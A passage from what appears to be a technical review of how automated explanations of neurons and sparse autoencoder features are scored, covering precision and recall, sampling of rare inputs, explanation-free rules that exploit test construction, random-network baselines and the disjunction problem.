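Huang and colleagues generated inputs that could distinguish rival explanations instead of waiting for such inputs to turn up. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that an explanation covers and wrote a sentence around each. For the invented neuron, about half of these sentences would mention 2001. This method can't reveal when the neuron is active on something the explanation omits. To find those cases, the researchers searched a large corpus for strings that activated the neuron and had GPT-3.5 judge whether each one fitted the explanation. They excluded sentences where the explanation was too vague to decide.

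They applied this to 300 neurons of GPT-2 XL, drawn at random from about 1,700 whose explanations scored at least 0.8. (OpenAI counted just over 1,000.) Of the strings that fitted an explanation, 64 per cent activated the neuron (the explanation's *precision*). Of the strings that activated the neuron, 50 per cent fitted the explanation (its *recall*). The harmonic mean of the two, F1, was 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons got an F1 of zero, so GPT-4 had found something real, but much less than the scores suggested. Within the sample, F1 had a correlation of −0.1 with the original score.

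That last correlation is not as bad as it sounds, because every explanation in the sample had already scored between 0.8 and 1, and correlations over a narrow range tend to be weak. It does show that an explanation scoring 0.95 was no more likely to do well in the audit than one scoring 0.82. The audit was also strict, since it counted any activation above zero, while OpenAI's explainer was given only the excerpts with the strongest activations. These results are for GPT-4 in early 2023, so they don't show how accurate explainers are now.

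The individual errors are more instructive than the averages. GPT-4 had explained one neuron as "days of the week". The neuron was also consistently active on names such as "Google" and "Facebook" when they followed the word "on", and the days of the week it failed to activate on did not follow "on". Another neuron's explanation was "small or minor changes, issues or improvements". When Huang and colleagues replaced each adjective with its opposite, so that "a negligible impact on the economy" became "a drastic impact", the neuron was about as active as before. At least six of the 100 explanations they inspected by hand had this problem with opposites. These inputs are ordinary, but a phrase like "on Facebook" makes up so little of all text that five excerpts picked at random would probably miss it.

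### Too broad and too narrow

The explanation "the years 2000 and 2001" is too broad, and some scoring methods cannot penalise breadth even with unlimited data. Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate this with a unit that is active on pets and is tested on six pictures, including two dogs and a cat. Overlap is the number of pictures that both activate the unit and fit the explanation, divided by the number that do at least one of these.

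| Explanation | Recall | Precision | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

"Animal" gets a perfect score on recall, and "dog" and "cat" get perfect scores on precision. Only overlap ranks "pet" above all the others. The weakness of recall matters in practice because a common test, showing people a unit's top inputs and asking whether a description fits them, measures only recall.

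Oikarinen and colleagues turned the example into two tests of a metric. Both start from a unit's correct explanation, written as a list of ones and zeros showing which inputs it applies to. The *missing-labels test* changes about half of the ones to zeros at random, which imitates an explanation that is too narrow. The *extra-labels test* is the random doubling described earlier, which imitates one that is too broad. A sound metric should give the altered list a lower score. A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for over 90 per cent of units, both on real units from vision and language models and on simulated units that match a concept perfectly.

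Of the 18 metrics, five passed: Pearson correlation, cosine similarity (which compares the directions of two lists of numbers), F1, overlap, and the area under a curve that plots precision against recall. Most of the failures have the same cause, which is that interesting units are inactive nearly all the time. Take balanced accuracy, the usual score for detection and fuzzing. Let a unit be active on a share $\gamma$ of inputs, and let an explanation cover all of those and as many again. The explanation is right about every activating input and wrong about $\gamma$ of the remaining $1-\gamma$, so its balanced accuracy is

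$$1-\frac{\gamma}{2(1-\gamma)}$$

For a unit active on one input in a thousand, this score is 0.9995, only 0.05% below perfect, even though the explanation is wrong about half of what it covers. Its overlap with the unit's activity is 0.5, however rare that activity is.

Correlation passes the extra-labels test on a fair sample of inputs but fails it under top-and-random sampling. Oikarinen and colleagues used 25 top inputs and 25 random ones, and ran a thousand simulated trials of the test at each of several activation frequencies. Huang and colleagues' formula, with 25 in place of 5, predicts the results almost exactly.

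| Share of inputs that activate the unit | Predicted chance of catching the extra labels | Simulated trials in which the score fell |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 92.8% | 92.8% |
| 1% | 22.2% | 22.6% |
| 0.1% | 2.5% | 2.7% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 0.1% |

So top-and-random sampling fails for the same reason the year-2000 test does. The top inputs cannot reveal that an explanation is too broad, and there are too few random inputs to do so. The sampling easily catches explanations that are too narrow, because half of the sample consists of inputs they should cover.

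Real mistakes usually have some logic to them, unlike random extra labels, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test with real broader concepts from WordNet, a database that arranges English nouns by kind. They called the results essentially identical, which was true for the sound metrics. But the detection rate rose from 47 to 70 per cent for top-and-random correlation, and from zero to 65 per cent for balanced accuracy. The random version therefore exaggerates how often these two metrics miss errors, though both still failed the test with real concepts. In a separate comparison on units whose correct concept is known, such as the output neurons of image classifiers, plain correlation was the best metric at ranking correct explanations above incorrect ones. It averaged 0.88 out of 1, against 0.66 for the top-and-random version.

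### "Dog or cat"

If the table of animals had a row for "dog or cat", it would read 1, 1, 1, the same as "pet". This is a fair rival, because Oikarinen and colleagues allow explanations of the form "water OR river" and themselves describe the unit as active on "pets (i.e. dogs or cats)". The two explanations tie under all five sound metrics, for the same reason that "domesticated animal" and "pet" do. The tests with missing and extra labels can't expose this, because they work by changing which inputs the explanation applies to. A better metric can catch explanations that are too broad or too narrow, but it can't distinguish between explanations that apply to the same inputs.

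A picture of a hamster would separate the two rivals, but only if the dataset contains one. If the only pets there are dogs and cats, the share $p$ of inputs that separate them is zero, so $3/p$ is infinite and no amount of sampling from that dataset will help. Someone has to notice that hamsters are missing, which requires having both rivals in mind.

Oikarinen and colleagues call "pet" the ground truth in this example, which they can do because they invented the neuron. For real neurons, they reject comparing an explanation with a single "correct" one, because they doubt that many of them have a single correct explanation. Some neurons are active on several unrelated things, and others on visual patterns that have no name. For such neurons, they prefer to measure how well an explanation fits. That is reasonable if the aim is prediction, but it gives no reason to prefer "pet" to "dog or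 cat" until the inputs include a hamster.

### Explanations that change with the dataset

Whether two explanations tie depends on the text a researcher uses, because $p$ is a share of that text. "2001" might appear in one news excerpt in a thousand and in no Victorian novel. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues, 2021) documents the effect in BERT, an early language model from Google. The sentences that most activated neuron 221 looked like song titles in one dataset and like dated events in another. A researcher who had used only one of the datasets would have confidently written a simple explanation. Even randomly chosen combinations of neurons gave the same false impression of a single concept. The researchers attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to common datasets covering only a narrow part of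 the English that people could write.

Oikarinen and colleagues suggest a further cause, that the BERT study looked only at top activations and so in effect measured recall. They are probably right that a metric covering all activations would have revealed flaws in some of the tidy explanations within a single dataset. But it could not have revealed a flaw in the "song titles" explanation if the neuron's other activity was all on sentences missing from the dataset.

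*From Input to Output* (September 2026) shows the same problem in a current tool. It describes an automated agent that explains features of sparse autoencoders. For one feature, Neuronpedia had 45 stored examples, mostly of the English word "the", and an explainer that read them would naturally have written about "the". The agent instead tested every token in the model's vocabulary in a short context. Twenty-two tokens activated the feature, and none occurred in the 45 examples. The single token "InThe" activated it most strongly, followed by forms such as the Italian *nei* and *nella* ("in the"), with related forms from French, Arabic, Thai and Hebrew.

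A scan of this kind gets around rarity because it tests every token, however seldom people write it. But it works only for single tokens. Nobody can test all possible sentences, so a feature that is active on "stop" only after "don't" would need a different search. The scan also didn't settle which explanation was right. The most specific hypothesis, Italian words of the *nel* and *nella* type, scored perfectly on activating the feature and on excluding tokens just outside its boundary. Yet "InThe", which is not Italian, produced the highest activation of all. Checks that start from what an explanation covers score narrow explanations too generously, just as precision does with "dog".

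Training can also create exceptions that no one would think to look for. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) describes *feature absorption*, which Chanin and colleagues had studied earlier. Sparse autoencoders keep few features active, so if one feature covers mathematics and another covers algebra, the autoencoder can leave the mathematics feature inactive whenever the algebra feature is active. "Mathematics" and "mathematics except algebra" then differ only on passages about algebra, and the second explanation is accurate. Lewis's preference for natural properties would favour the first, which wrongly predicts that the mathematics feature is active on those passages. It is therefore safer to apply the preference only to rivals that still tie after someone has tested the likely exceptions.

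### Finding the rare inputs

One remedy is to replace random negative examples with *near misses*, inputs that resemble the activating ones but leave the unit inactive. Paulo and colleagues point out that most features are active on less than 0.1 per cent of the data. A random sample of the rest is so varied that it will hardly ever contain the word that most activates the feature in the wrong context, so it can't show whether the feature needs the context or only the word. Detection with twenty random negatives would catch a mistake that affects one excerpt in a thousand about 2 per cent of the time. If one near miss in five exposes the mistake, fourteen are enough for a 95 per cent chance of catching it.

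Both EleutherAI and Paulo and colleagues propose finding near misses by looking at a feature's neighbours, the other features with similar directions. For the feature active on "stop" after "don't", a neighbour might be active on "stop" in road signs, and excerpts that activate only the neighbour would count against the explanation "the word *stop*". But neighbours are often active together, a problem EleutherAI had not fully solved in 2024, and it reported its results only in an appendix. A feature's neighbours, and therefore the mistakes they can expose, can also change with the random starting point of the autoencoder's training. In *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, Delisle and Tan (2026) trained autoencoders on the same model from different random starting points, and only 44 to 68 per cent of features had a close match in another run.

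Near misses also distort the score. An explanation that does badly on a collection of hard cases may be fine on ordinary text, and the score no longer shows which. *Importance sampling* is a standard statistical way to choose informative inputs without this distortion. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Top Activations*, apply it to studies in which paid online raters judge whether an explanation fits an image. Asking raters about all 50,000 images in a standard test set would cost about \$600 for a single explanation. Write $\bar a(x)$ for the unit's activation on image $x$ and $\bar c(x)$ for the raters' verdict, each with its average subtracted and divided by its standard deviation. The correlation is then the average of $\bar a(x)\,\bar c(x)$ over all images. If researchers draw images with probabilities $q(x)$ instead of the uniform $p(x)$, they can correct for it with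 a weight:

$$\rho=\mathbb{E}_{x\sim q}\!\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,\bar a(x)\,\bar c(x)\right]$$

An image that was ten times as likely to be drawn counts a tenth as much. The estimate is most stable when $q(x)$ is proportional to the size of $\bar a(x)\,\bar c(x)$. The raters' verdicts aren't known in advance, so the method predicts them using a model that matches images to phrases and takes little compute. A fifth of the sampling probability is spread evenly across the images in case the predictions are bad.

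This method needed about 13 times fewer images for the same accuracy. Raters also made mistakes about 23 per cent of the time, too often to identify rare concepts reliably. If 50 of the 50,000 images show a lizard, a single rater would wrongly report lizards in about 11,500 of the others. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore combined several ratings of each image using Bayes' rule, and the two techniques together cut costs about fortyfold. They used the savings to compare five ways of explaining neurons in image models. The best achieved an average correlation of only about 0.2. Explainers based on large language models did no better than simpler methods, partly because they concentrated on top activations and wrote explanations that were too specific.

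For the year-2000 neuron, however, this choice of $q$ would hardly help. The product $\bar a(x)\,\bar c(x)$ is large where an input both activates the neuron and fits the explanation. Here that means text with "2000", and the rivals agree about such text. Text with "2001" fits the explanation but doesn't activate the neuron, so the product is small. If each year appears in one excerpt in a thousand, the recipe draws "2001" about once in a thousand times, no more often than uniform sampling does. This is because the recipe treats the spread of the verdicts as known, but the surplus year changes that spread. The measured savings come from image neurons with graded activations, where the problem is less severe.

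A better $q$ would take half of its draws from excerpts that a small model predicts will fit the explanation, regardless of how the neuron responds to them. A quarter of all draws would then contain "2001", so researchers would need only eleven excerpts, rather than 3,000, for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. With enough draws, the weights would still bring the estimated correlation down to its true value of about 0.71. Excerpts that activate the neuron but don't fit the explanation need a separate search, which is easier because researchers can compute the neuron's activation on every excerpt in the corpus before anyone reads them.

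## Scores that can be earned without reading the explanation

Better excerpts help only if the scoring model has to use the explanation to judge them. Chen tested this with simple rules that ignore the explanation and the words of the excerpts, and use only the way software assembled the test. On several public datasets, these *explanation-free rules* outscored language models that had read the explanation, because the software treats activating and non-activating excerpts differently in ways unrelated to their content.

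### Counting the marks

Neuronpedia keeps the results of past fuzzing tests, in which a scoring model judged whether the marked tokens in each excerpt fitted an explanation. Chen examined 1,001 of these tests, covering 500 randomly chosen features of GPT-2 small. A typical test has twenty activating excerpts and five non-activating ones. In an activating excerpt, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 0.3 times the highest in that excerpt. In a non-activating excerpt no token qualifies, so the software marks tokens at random positions. The number it marks is the average number of tokens with nonzero activation per activating excerpt, rounded up.

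Suppose a feature's activation in every activating excerpt is 10 on one token, 2 on the next and 1 on the one after. Only the first token passes the threshold, so each activating excerpt has one mark, but $n$ is 3, so each non-activating excerpt has three. Anyone who noticed the difference could get every answer right by counting marks, without reading the explanation. In the real tests, activating excerpts had 1.9 marks on average and non-activating ones had 3.6.

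Under Chen's count rule, the answer is "yes" unless an excerpt has exactly $n$ marks. This is correct for every non-activating excerpt and wrong only for the 6 per cent of activating excerpts that also have $n$ marks. The rule's balanced accuracy is 0.969, against 0.838 for the language models. The comparison is not quite fair, because the rule needs $n$, which the software computes from the true activations. A second rule doesn't need $n$. Its answer is "yes" for any excerpt with fewer marks than the most heavily marked one in the test. Chen thought of this rule after seeing the data, so he fixed it before testing it on another 500 features, where it scored 0.902 against the language models' 0.844. The 27 tests on Gemma features were too few to show whether the second rule beats the language models.

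Neuronpedia stores the verdicts but not the marks, so Chen had to rebuild the marks with the scoring software. The software reproduced the stored order of the excerpts in all 2,030 tests he ran, which is good evidence that it used the right $n$ and random positions.

The same reasoning limits every rule of this kind. Let $P_+$ and $P_-$ be the distributions of marks on activating and non-activating excerpts. Balanced accuracy is half of one plus the difference between the rates at which a rule answers "yes" to the two groups, and that difference cannot exceed the total variation distance (TV) between the distributions:

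$$\text{balanced accuracy}\le\tfrac12\big(1+\mathrm{TV}(P_+,P_-)\big)$$

The distance is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Giving each non-activating excerpt the marks of an activating one would make the distance 0, so no rule that counts marks could do better than guessing. The current version of delphi instead always marks the same position in a 32-token non-activating excerpt. Only 4.3 per cent of activating excerpts have a mark there, so a rule that checks only that position scores 0.978.

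### Position and order

Neuronpedia's stored excerpts for GPT-2 small are 17 tokens long, and the software centres them on the feature's strongest activation. In 91.3 per cent of activating excerpts, the peak is on the ninth token. Suppose a feature is equally active at the centre of twenty excerpts, inactive on their other tokens, and inactive throughout five more excerpts. A simulator that predicts 1 on the ninth token of every excerpt and 0 elsewhere is wrong about five of the 425 tokens, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.89 with the feature's activations. On the real features, this guess gets an average correlation of 0.732.

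Centring also affects fuzzing. The ninth token is almost always marked in activating excerpts and almost never in the others, so answering "yes" whenever it is marked gives a balanced accuracy of 0.979.

OpenAI's simulation tests have a different weakness, which comes from mixing top-activating excerpts with random ones. For 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL, Chen considered a hypothetical simulator that knows each excerpt's true average activation and predicts that average for every token in it. This simulator scores 0.288, while GPT-4 scores 0.160 using the explanations. Because the simulator uses the true activations, 0.288 is the highest possible score without distinguishing between tokens in the same excerpt. A simpler rule scores 0.227 by predicting 1 for every token in the five top excerpts, which OpenAI's files list first, and 0 for every token in the rest. GPT-4 never saw the order of the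 excerpts in the files, so it can't have used this rule.

Chen splits the correlation into a part earned within excerpts and a part earned between them:

$$r=r_w\sqrt{(1-v)(1-\hat v)}+r_b\sqrt{v\hat v}$$

Here $r_w$ is the correlation after subtracting each excerpt's average, and $r_b$ is the correlation between the averages. The share of the variance between excerpts is $v$ for the true activations and $\hat v$ for the predictions. Credit for predicting differences between excerpts is legitimate if the explanation earned it, as Chen says, but it can hide a difference between competing explanations. If a unit is active on *tea* in passages about cafés, the explanation "passages about cafés" scores only on the second term, while an explanation that mentions the word *tea* can score on both.

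### Do the scoring models use the cues?

The success of a rule that counts marks doesn't show that the language models were counting them. Chen compared activating excerpts within the same test and found that Gemini 2.0 Flash accepted excerpts without a central mark 24 percentage points less often than those with one. The difference for Llama 3.1 70B was 4 points, which could be chance. Neither model seemed to use the number of marks. Off-centre excerpts may be harder to judge, so the better evidence comes from an experiment in which Chen kept the text and changed only the marks on the non-activating excerpts. The count rule's score fell to 0.499, while Llama's changed by 0.001, so Llama's score had not depended on the marks.

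Chen also built a cleaner simulation test. For each of 49 features, he cut ten 64-token windows from web text, five with the feature's peak at a random position and five chosen at random. Guessing the central token now scores 0.003. He used Jev as the simulator, a commercial model from TypeSafe AI that chooses among fixed answers instead of generating text. Jev's average correlation was 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones, which belong to other features. TypeSafe AI has not disclosed how Jev works or what it was trained on, but the open model Llama 3.1 8B showed the same pattern, with 0.194 for real explanations and 0.019 for shuffled ones. So the explanations do contain information about the features that a language model can use.

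Jev scored higher on Neuronpedia's stored excerpts, at 0.478, though still well below the score from guessing that every peak is central. Chen varied centring and length separately and found that the higher score came from the excerpts' shorter length. Cutting the windows from 64 tokens to 17 raised Jev's score by 0.084, while centring lowered it by 0.006.

Chen also did not show that published rankings are wrong. Jev's ranking of the 49 features on the stored excerpts correlated at 0.732 with its ranking on the clean windows, but at only 0.512 with the ranking produced by guessing the centre. By the criterion Chen had set beforehand, these results did not show that the cues distort the order. This is only mildly reassuring, because he could not find out whether his test would detect a real reordering. When he planted a central cue in clean data, scores rose but the order hardly changed.

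Chen was able to recheck one published comparison, in which Paulo and colleagues had reported median fuzzing scores of 0.76 for a large autoencoder on Gemma 2 9B and 0.73 for a smaller one. His rerun did not reproduce the larger autoencoder's advantage even before he removed the mark cues, and removing them changed the gap by only 0.004.

### Picking the better of two explanations

Neuronpedia has more than one explanation for many features. Most of the 49 features have two, and Chen had Jev score all 105 explanations on both the stored excerpts and the clean windows. The same explanation scored highest on both datasets for 36 features. Chance would give about 24, so the scores contain some information about which explanation is better.

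The other 13 features aren't enough to show that the cues in the stored excerpts favoured the wrong explanation. Chen repeatedly split each dataset in half and compared the winners. They differed between halves of the same dataset for 25 per cent of features in one dataset and 31 per cent in the other, and between halves of different datasets for 29 per cent. Switching to a different kind of excerpt therefore changed the winner about as often as switching to other excerpts of the same kind. With ten clean windows per feature, the test can't show whether the cues affect the choice, and the choice itself is often unreliable.

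If we treat every feature as having two explanations, a disagreement rate of about 30 per cent could arise in two very different ways. One is undersampling. Half a dataset might identify the better explanation 82 per cent of the time for every feature, which gives a disagreement rate of $2\times0.82\times0.18$, or about 0.30. A little over three times as much text would then raise the 82 per cent to 95 per cent, if the errors behave like ordinary sampling noise. Alternatively, half a dataset might always find the better explanation for 40 per cent of features, while the other 60 per cent are ties that come out at random, which gives a rate of $0.6\times0.5$, also 0.30. Those ties could be due to coextension, which more text of the same kind would not resolve. The disagreement rate alone doesn't distinguish the two cases, but repeating the test with a few hundred windows per feature probably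 would.

Jev can easily tell real explanations from shuffled ones and still have trouble here, because a shuffled explanation is usually about something unrelated. If "hot drinks" scores far above "legal contracts" for some unit, then the words of the explanation matter, but "drinks that contain caffeine" would also score far above "legal contracts". Beating a shuffled explanation therefore rules out unrelated explanations but gives almost no reason to prefer one of two similar ones.

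### Changing the settings

Chen's split halves differed only in their excerpts. Van der Ben and colleagues varied several settings, one at a time, for up to about 270 features from each of two language models, Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, with Gemini Flash as the scorer. They used the paraphrases described earlier, four sources of text, five random draws of activating excerpts and two explainers. The table gives the share of the variation due to stable differences between features, the same measure as before, first for Pythia and then for Apertus. Values below 0.5 are conventionally considered poor.

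| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| source of text | 0.03, 0.16 | 0.15, 0.41 | 0.08, 0.02 |
| random draw | −0.02, −0.05 | 0.18, 0.07 | 0.35, 0.16 |
| explainer | 0.57, 0.44 | 0.75, 0.85 | 0.30, 0.13 |
| wording | 0.86, 0.93 | 0.82, 0.93 | 0.24, 0.27 |

A feature's simulation score on one random draw did not predict its score on the next. The ten best-scoring features in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as random picks would. For one Pythia feature, all five draws led to nearly the same explanation, about algebraic equations, but the simulation scores ranged from −0.18 to 0.73.

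Luck with individual features can't fully explain the differences between draws. On Pythia, the average simulation score over all features was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another, but averages over some 240 features should differ by only a few hundredths by chance. The five draws also ranked in the same order on Apertus, with similar averages. One possible cause is a random seed shared by all features. It could have put strong and weak excerpts in the same order for every feature, so that any tendency of the scorer to give higher numbers early in a list would raise or lower all the scores together. Correcting for this shared shift would still not make the scores reliable, because a rough calculation from the published averages and spreads puts the stable share at about 0.12 for Pythia and 0.04 for Apertus.

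Low figures for the source of text are easier to justify, because a feature may really be more active in code than in encyclopedia articles. But very different explanations can both score well when each is tested on a different kind of text. For one Apertus feature, the explainer produced "headings, titles, or introductory sections" when given general web text and "assembly language code" when given software. These explanations scored 0.68 and 0.82, each on the kind of text it was based on. Scoring each explanation on the other's text would be a much better test of which to prefer.

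Researchers often use these scores to compare types of sparse autoencoder. In the breakdown by van der Ben and colleagues, autoencoder type accounted for at most 3 per cent of the variation, except for detection on Apertus, where it accounted for 15 per cent. They also advise against relying on fuzzing alone, but Paulo and colleagues found that fuzzing agreed with human ratings better than simulation or detection did, with a rank correlation of 0.69 over 81 explanations. Both may be right, since a score can separate good explanations from bad ones across many features and still be too noisy for choosing between two decent explanations of the same feature.

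### What to report beside a score

Repeating a test can miss a cue that is present in every setting. Chen points out that such a cue adds no variation, so a score that comes entirely from it could look perfectly stable. Researchers therefore need several controls.

| Control | What it helps to rule out |
|---|---|
| the best explanation-free rule on the same excerpts | credit available from marks, position or order |
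| a shuffled explanation | credit that an unrelated explanation would also earn |
| the within-excerpt part of the correlation | credit for the topic alone |
| several new draws of excerpts | a lucky sample |
| the same procedure on an untrained network | a score that doesn't depend on what the network learned |

Chen would count a score as evidence about an explanation only if the real explanation beats the best explanation-free rule and a shuffled explanation does not. This is a sensible minimum, and it requires little computation because the rules need no language model. He also recommends cutting windows at random positions and giving non-activating excerpts the same pattern of marks as activating ones. Oikarinen and colleagues add that scoring should use only excerpts the explainer has not seen.

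Two similar explanations could both pass all of these checks. To choose between them, a researcher should score both on the same excerpts, repeat the comparison on new draws of excerpts, and report how often each scores higher. If "hot drinks" scores higher than "drinks that contain caffeine" in seven of ten draws, publishing only "hot drinks" would hide how weak the evidence for it is.

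## Explanations of untrained networks and the principle of charity

A network with random weights has learned nothing, so it can show whether explanations score well when there is no learned concept to find. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) ran this test in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* and found that explanations often score well in large random models. Chen takes the result to mean that the scores are insensitive to the model. That seems right about the average scores, but individual explanations differ a good deal in what they get right.

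### Random weights

Heap and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open language models, in five sizes from 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained sparse autoencoders on several versions of each model:

- the ordinary trained network
- the network as it stood before training
- the trained network with all its weights replaced by random numbers of the same mean and variance
- the same, but with the trained embeddings kept (the vectors that stand for tokens when they enter the network)
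- a control with trained weights, in which every occurrence of a token got a fresh random vector, so that "cat" never looked the same twice

Llama 3.1 70B explained 100 randomly chosen features from each autoencoder and scored the explanations by fuzzing. The score was the chance that a correctly marked excerpt ranks above a wrongly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5. The scores for trained and random networks overlapped on the largest model, while the control stayed near 0.5. On the smallest model, the random networks scored noticeably lower than the trained one.

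One measure did separate them. *Token entropy* is 0 if all of a feature's activation falls on a single token, and it rises as the activation spreads over more tokens. Heap and colleagues print sixteen randomly chosen features for each of four versions of the largest model, two from each of eight layers. These are the averages:

| Version | Score | Entropy, layers 0–12 | Entropy, layers 16–28 |
|---|---|---|---|
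| trained | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.52 |
| random, trained embeddings kept | 0.87 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| random throughout | 0.87 | 0.11 | 0.07 |
| fresh noise for each token | 0.49 | 0.56 | 0.52 |

Sixteen features is a small sample, but the pattern agrees with the full results. Later features in the trained network are active on a wider variety of tokens, while features in the random networks stay limited to one or two tokens at every layer. Entropy alone can't identify learning, because the trained network's late features have the same average entropy as the noise. Only the trained network has features that are active on many different tokens and that a short explanation still predicts.

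### Random directions

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised parts of the autoencoder and left the language models, Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, unchanged. An autoencoder has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which holds the features' directions. The *frozen decoder* baseline keeps the directions at random values. The *soft-frozen decoder* lets each direction change but keeps its cosine similarity to its random starting point at 0.8 or higher. The *frozen encoder* keeps the encoder's weights random and learns only the thresholds and the directions.

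GPT-4o mini explained 200 features of each kind and then judged 100 excerpts per feature, half of which activated it. Average accuracy was 0.90 for the fully trained autoencoder and 0.88 for the soft-frozen one (the abstract gives 0.87). Korznikov and colleagues also compared three measures besides accuracy. *Explained variance* is the share of the variation in the model's activations that the autoencoder reproduces. *Sparse probing* tests how well a single feature identifies a concept such as sentiment; guessing would score 0.5. *Causal editing* tests whether swapping features can change one fact, such as which country Paris is in, without changing others. The table gives results for one type of autoencoder on Gemma.

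| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Sparse probing | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The abstract's claim that the baselines match the trained autoencoders is too strong. Across both models, the trained autoencoder did significantly better on explained variance in all 30 comparisons, on sparse probing in 21 and on causal editing in 20. But explained variance is a poor measure of whether an autoencoder has found the right features. When Korznikov and colleagues built artificial data from 3,200 known features, some much more frequent than others, three of four autoencoder types explained about 71 per cent of the variance but recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of the features.

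The soft-frozen result is also less surprising than it looks. A direction $d$ that keeps a cosine of 0.8 with its random start $r$ can have the form

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $u$ is any direction at right angles to $r$. Gemma-2-2B's activations have 2,304 dimensions, and in so many dimensions a random direction is almost at right angles to any given feature, with a typical cosine of about 0.02. Training can therefore raise the cosine to about 0.6, roughly thirty times the chance level, without breaking the rule. That is a lot of room to learn.

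More importantly, a feature's explanation describes when the feature is active, which the encoder determines. Activity is random only when the encoder is frozen, and in that case only about 30 per cent of features had explanations that scored above 0.7. So this experiment shows that a good score is poor evidence about a feature's direction, which matters to anyone who wants to steer the model with it. It doesn't show that explanations of arbitrary activity score as well as explanations of learned activity.

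### What the explanations got right

The pessimistic reading of the random-network results is that explainers find sense where nothing was learned. The obvious reply is that a random network still carries information about its input. Each token enters as a fixed vector, and the same random weights act on it every time. Suppose the input is $x=Dz$, where $z$ is a list that is mostly zeros and records which tokens or topics are present. Multiplying by a random matrix $W$ gives

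$$Wx=(WD)z$$

The directions have changed from $D$ to $WD$, but $z$ is the same, so an autoencoder can still find it. Heap and colleagues also found signs that random layers make activations sparser, and they leave open which effect matters more. The control supports the reply, because scores fell to chance once tokens no longer had fixed vectors. Earlier work on chess, which Heap and colleagues cite, also supports it. Autoencoders found far more meaningful structure in trained chess networks than in random ones, and a useful chess concept such as a fork has no token of its own that a random network could pass along.

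On this view, the explanations are true as descriptions of correlations and false only if we take them as claims about learned concepts. That fits some of the printed features. One feature of a random network is active only on "&", and its explanation, the ampersand used to join words or names, scored a perfect 1. Another is active only on "vegetables", and its explanation, which named the word, scored 0.96.

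It doesn't work for a feature that is active on the token "hand". The explainer described the feature as "references to physical body parts or objects held in the hand". This explanation scored 0.917, although three of the five printed excerpts contain the phrase "on the other hand". It also predicts activity on "elbow", which is very unlikely for a feature with almost all its activation on one token. Random inactive excerpts seldom mention elbows, so the test didn't detect this mistake and wouldn't detect the one about the year 2001 either.

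A stranger case is a feature that is active on "cou", in words such as "couple" and the French *parcourez*. Its explanation was "polite expressions of gratitude" and scored 0.946, although none of the printed excerpts expresses gratitude. The scoring model may have relied on something other than the explanation, such as the marks that Chen studied, and a shuffled explanation would help to check this. A similar misreading occurred in the trained Pythia, where a feature that is active in names such as Kreep and Kreiger got the explanation "prefixes or words starting with 'Re'", indicating repetition or return, and scored 0.961. The pessimists are partly right, since explainers add meaning that isn't there, but explainers do this with trained networks as well as random ones.

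A feature can correlate with a property without representing it. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) adapts three conditions for representation from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding. Activations represent a property if they carry information about it, if the network uses that information in its task, and if they can misrepresent it. They can misrepresent it if a researcher can make the network treat an input as having the property by inserting the information where it doesn't belong. The "vegetables" feature meets only the first condition. A random network performs no task well, so removing the feature would not impair its performance, and no output would count as mistaking a text for one about vegetables.

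### Choosing the reading with the fewest mistakes

The condition about misrepresentation poses a problem for the usual way of choosing explanations. If we read an explanation as a statement of when a unit should be active, it counts as a mistake when the unit is active elsewhere or inactive where the explanation applies. A perfect score requires no mistakes of either kind, so choosing the highest-scoring explanation in effect means choosing the reading on which the unit is right most often. This is a form of charity, the principle behind Davidson's advice to interpret others "in a way that optimizes agreement" (quoted in *A Computational-Hermeneutic Approach for Conceptual Explicitation*, 2019).

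Suppose a neuron in an image model is tested on 1,000 pictures. It is equally active on 90 dogs and 10 foxes, and inactive on the other 900 pictures, which show neither animal. If the neuron is explained as detecting "dog", its responses to the foxes count as ten mistakes, and the explanation has a correlation of 0.94 with its activity. If it is explained as detecting "dog or fox", there are no mistakes and the correlation is 1. The second explanation scores higher because it counts the responses to foxes as correct.

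More pictures of foxes can reverse this. Suppose the ten foxes appear at dusk, 30 of the other pictures now show foxes in daylight, and the neuron is inactive on those 30.

| Explanation | Mistakes | Score |
|---|---|---|
| dog | 10 | 0.94 |
| dog or fox | 30 | 0.86 |
| dog, or fox at dusk | 0 | 1 |

"Dog" now scores higher than "dog or fox" (eleven pictures of foxes in daylight would have been enough), but a more elaborate disjunction scores higher than both. However many pictures we add, some explanation will list exactly the cases in which the neuron is active, and it will score 1.

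The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the *disjunction problem*. Landau and Keren (2026), in *The Concept of Representation in ML*, illustrate it with a brain state that dogs normally cause, but that a horse causes in poor light. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents "dog or horse in poor light", and it isn't mistaken when the cause is a horse. A theory that leaves no room for mistakes can't distinguish representing something from merely responding to it. Landau and Keren conclude that correlation alone can't determine what a state represents.

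### Ways to keep the foxes as errors

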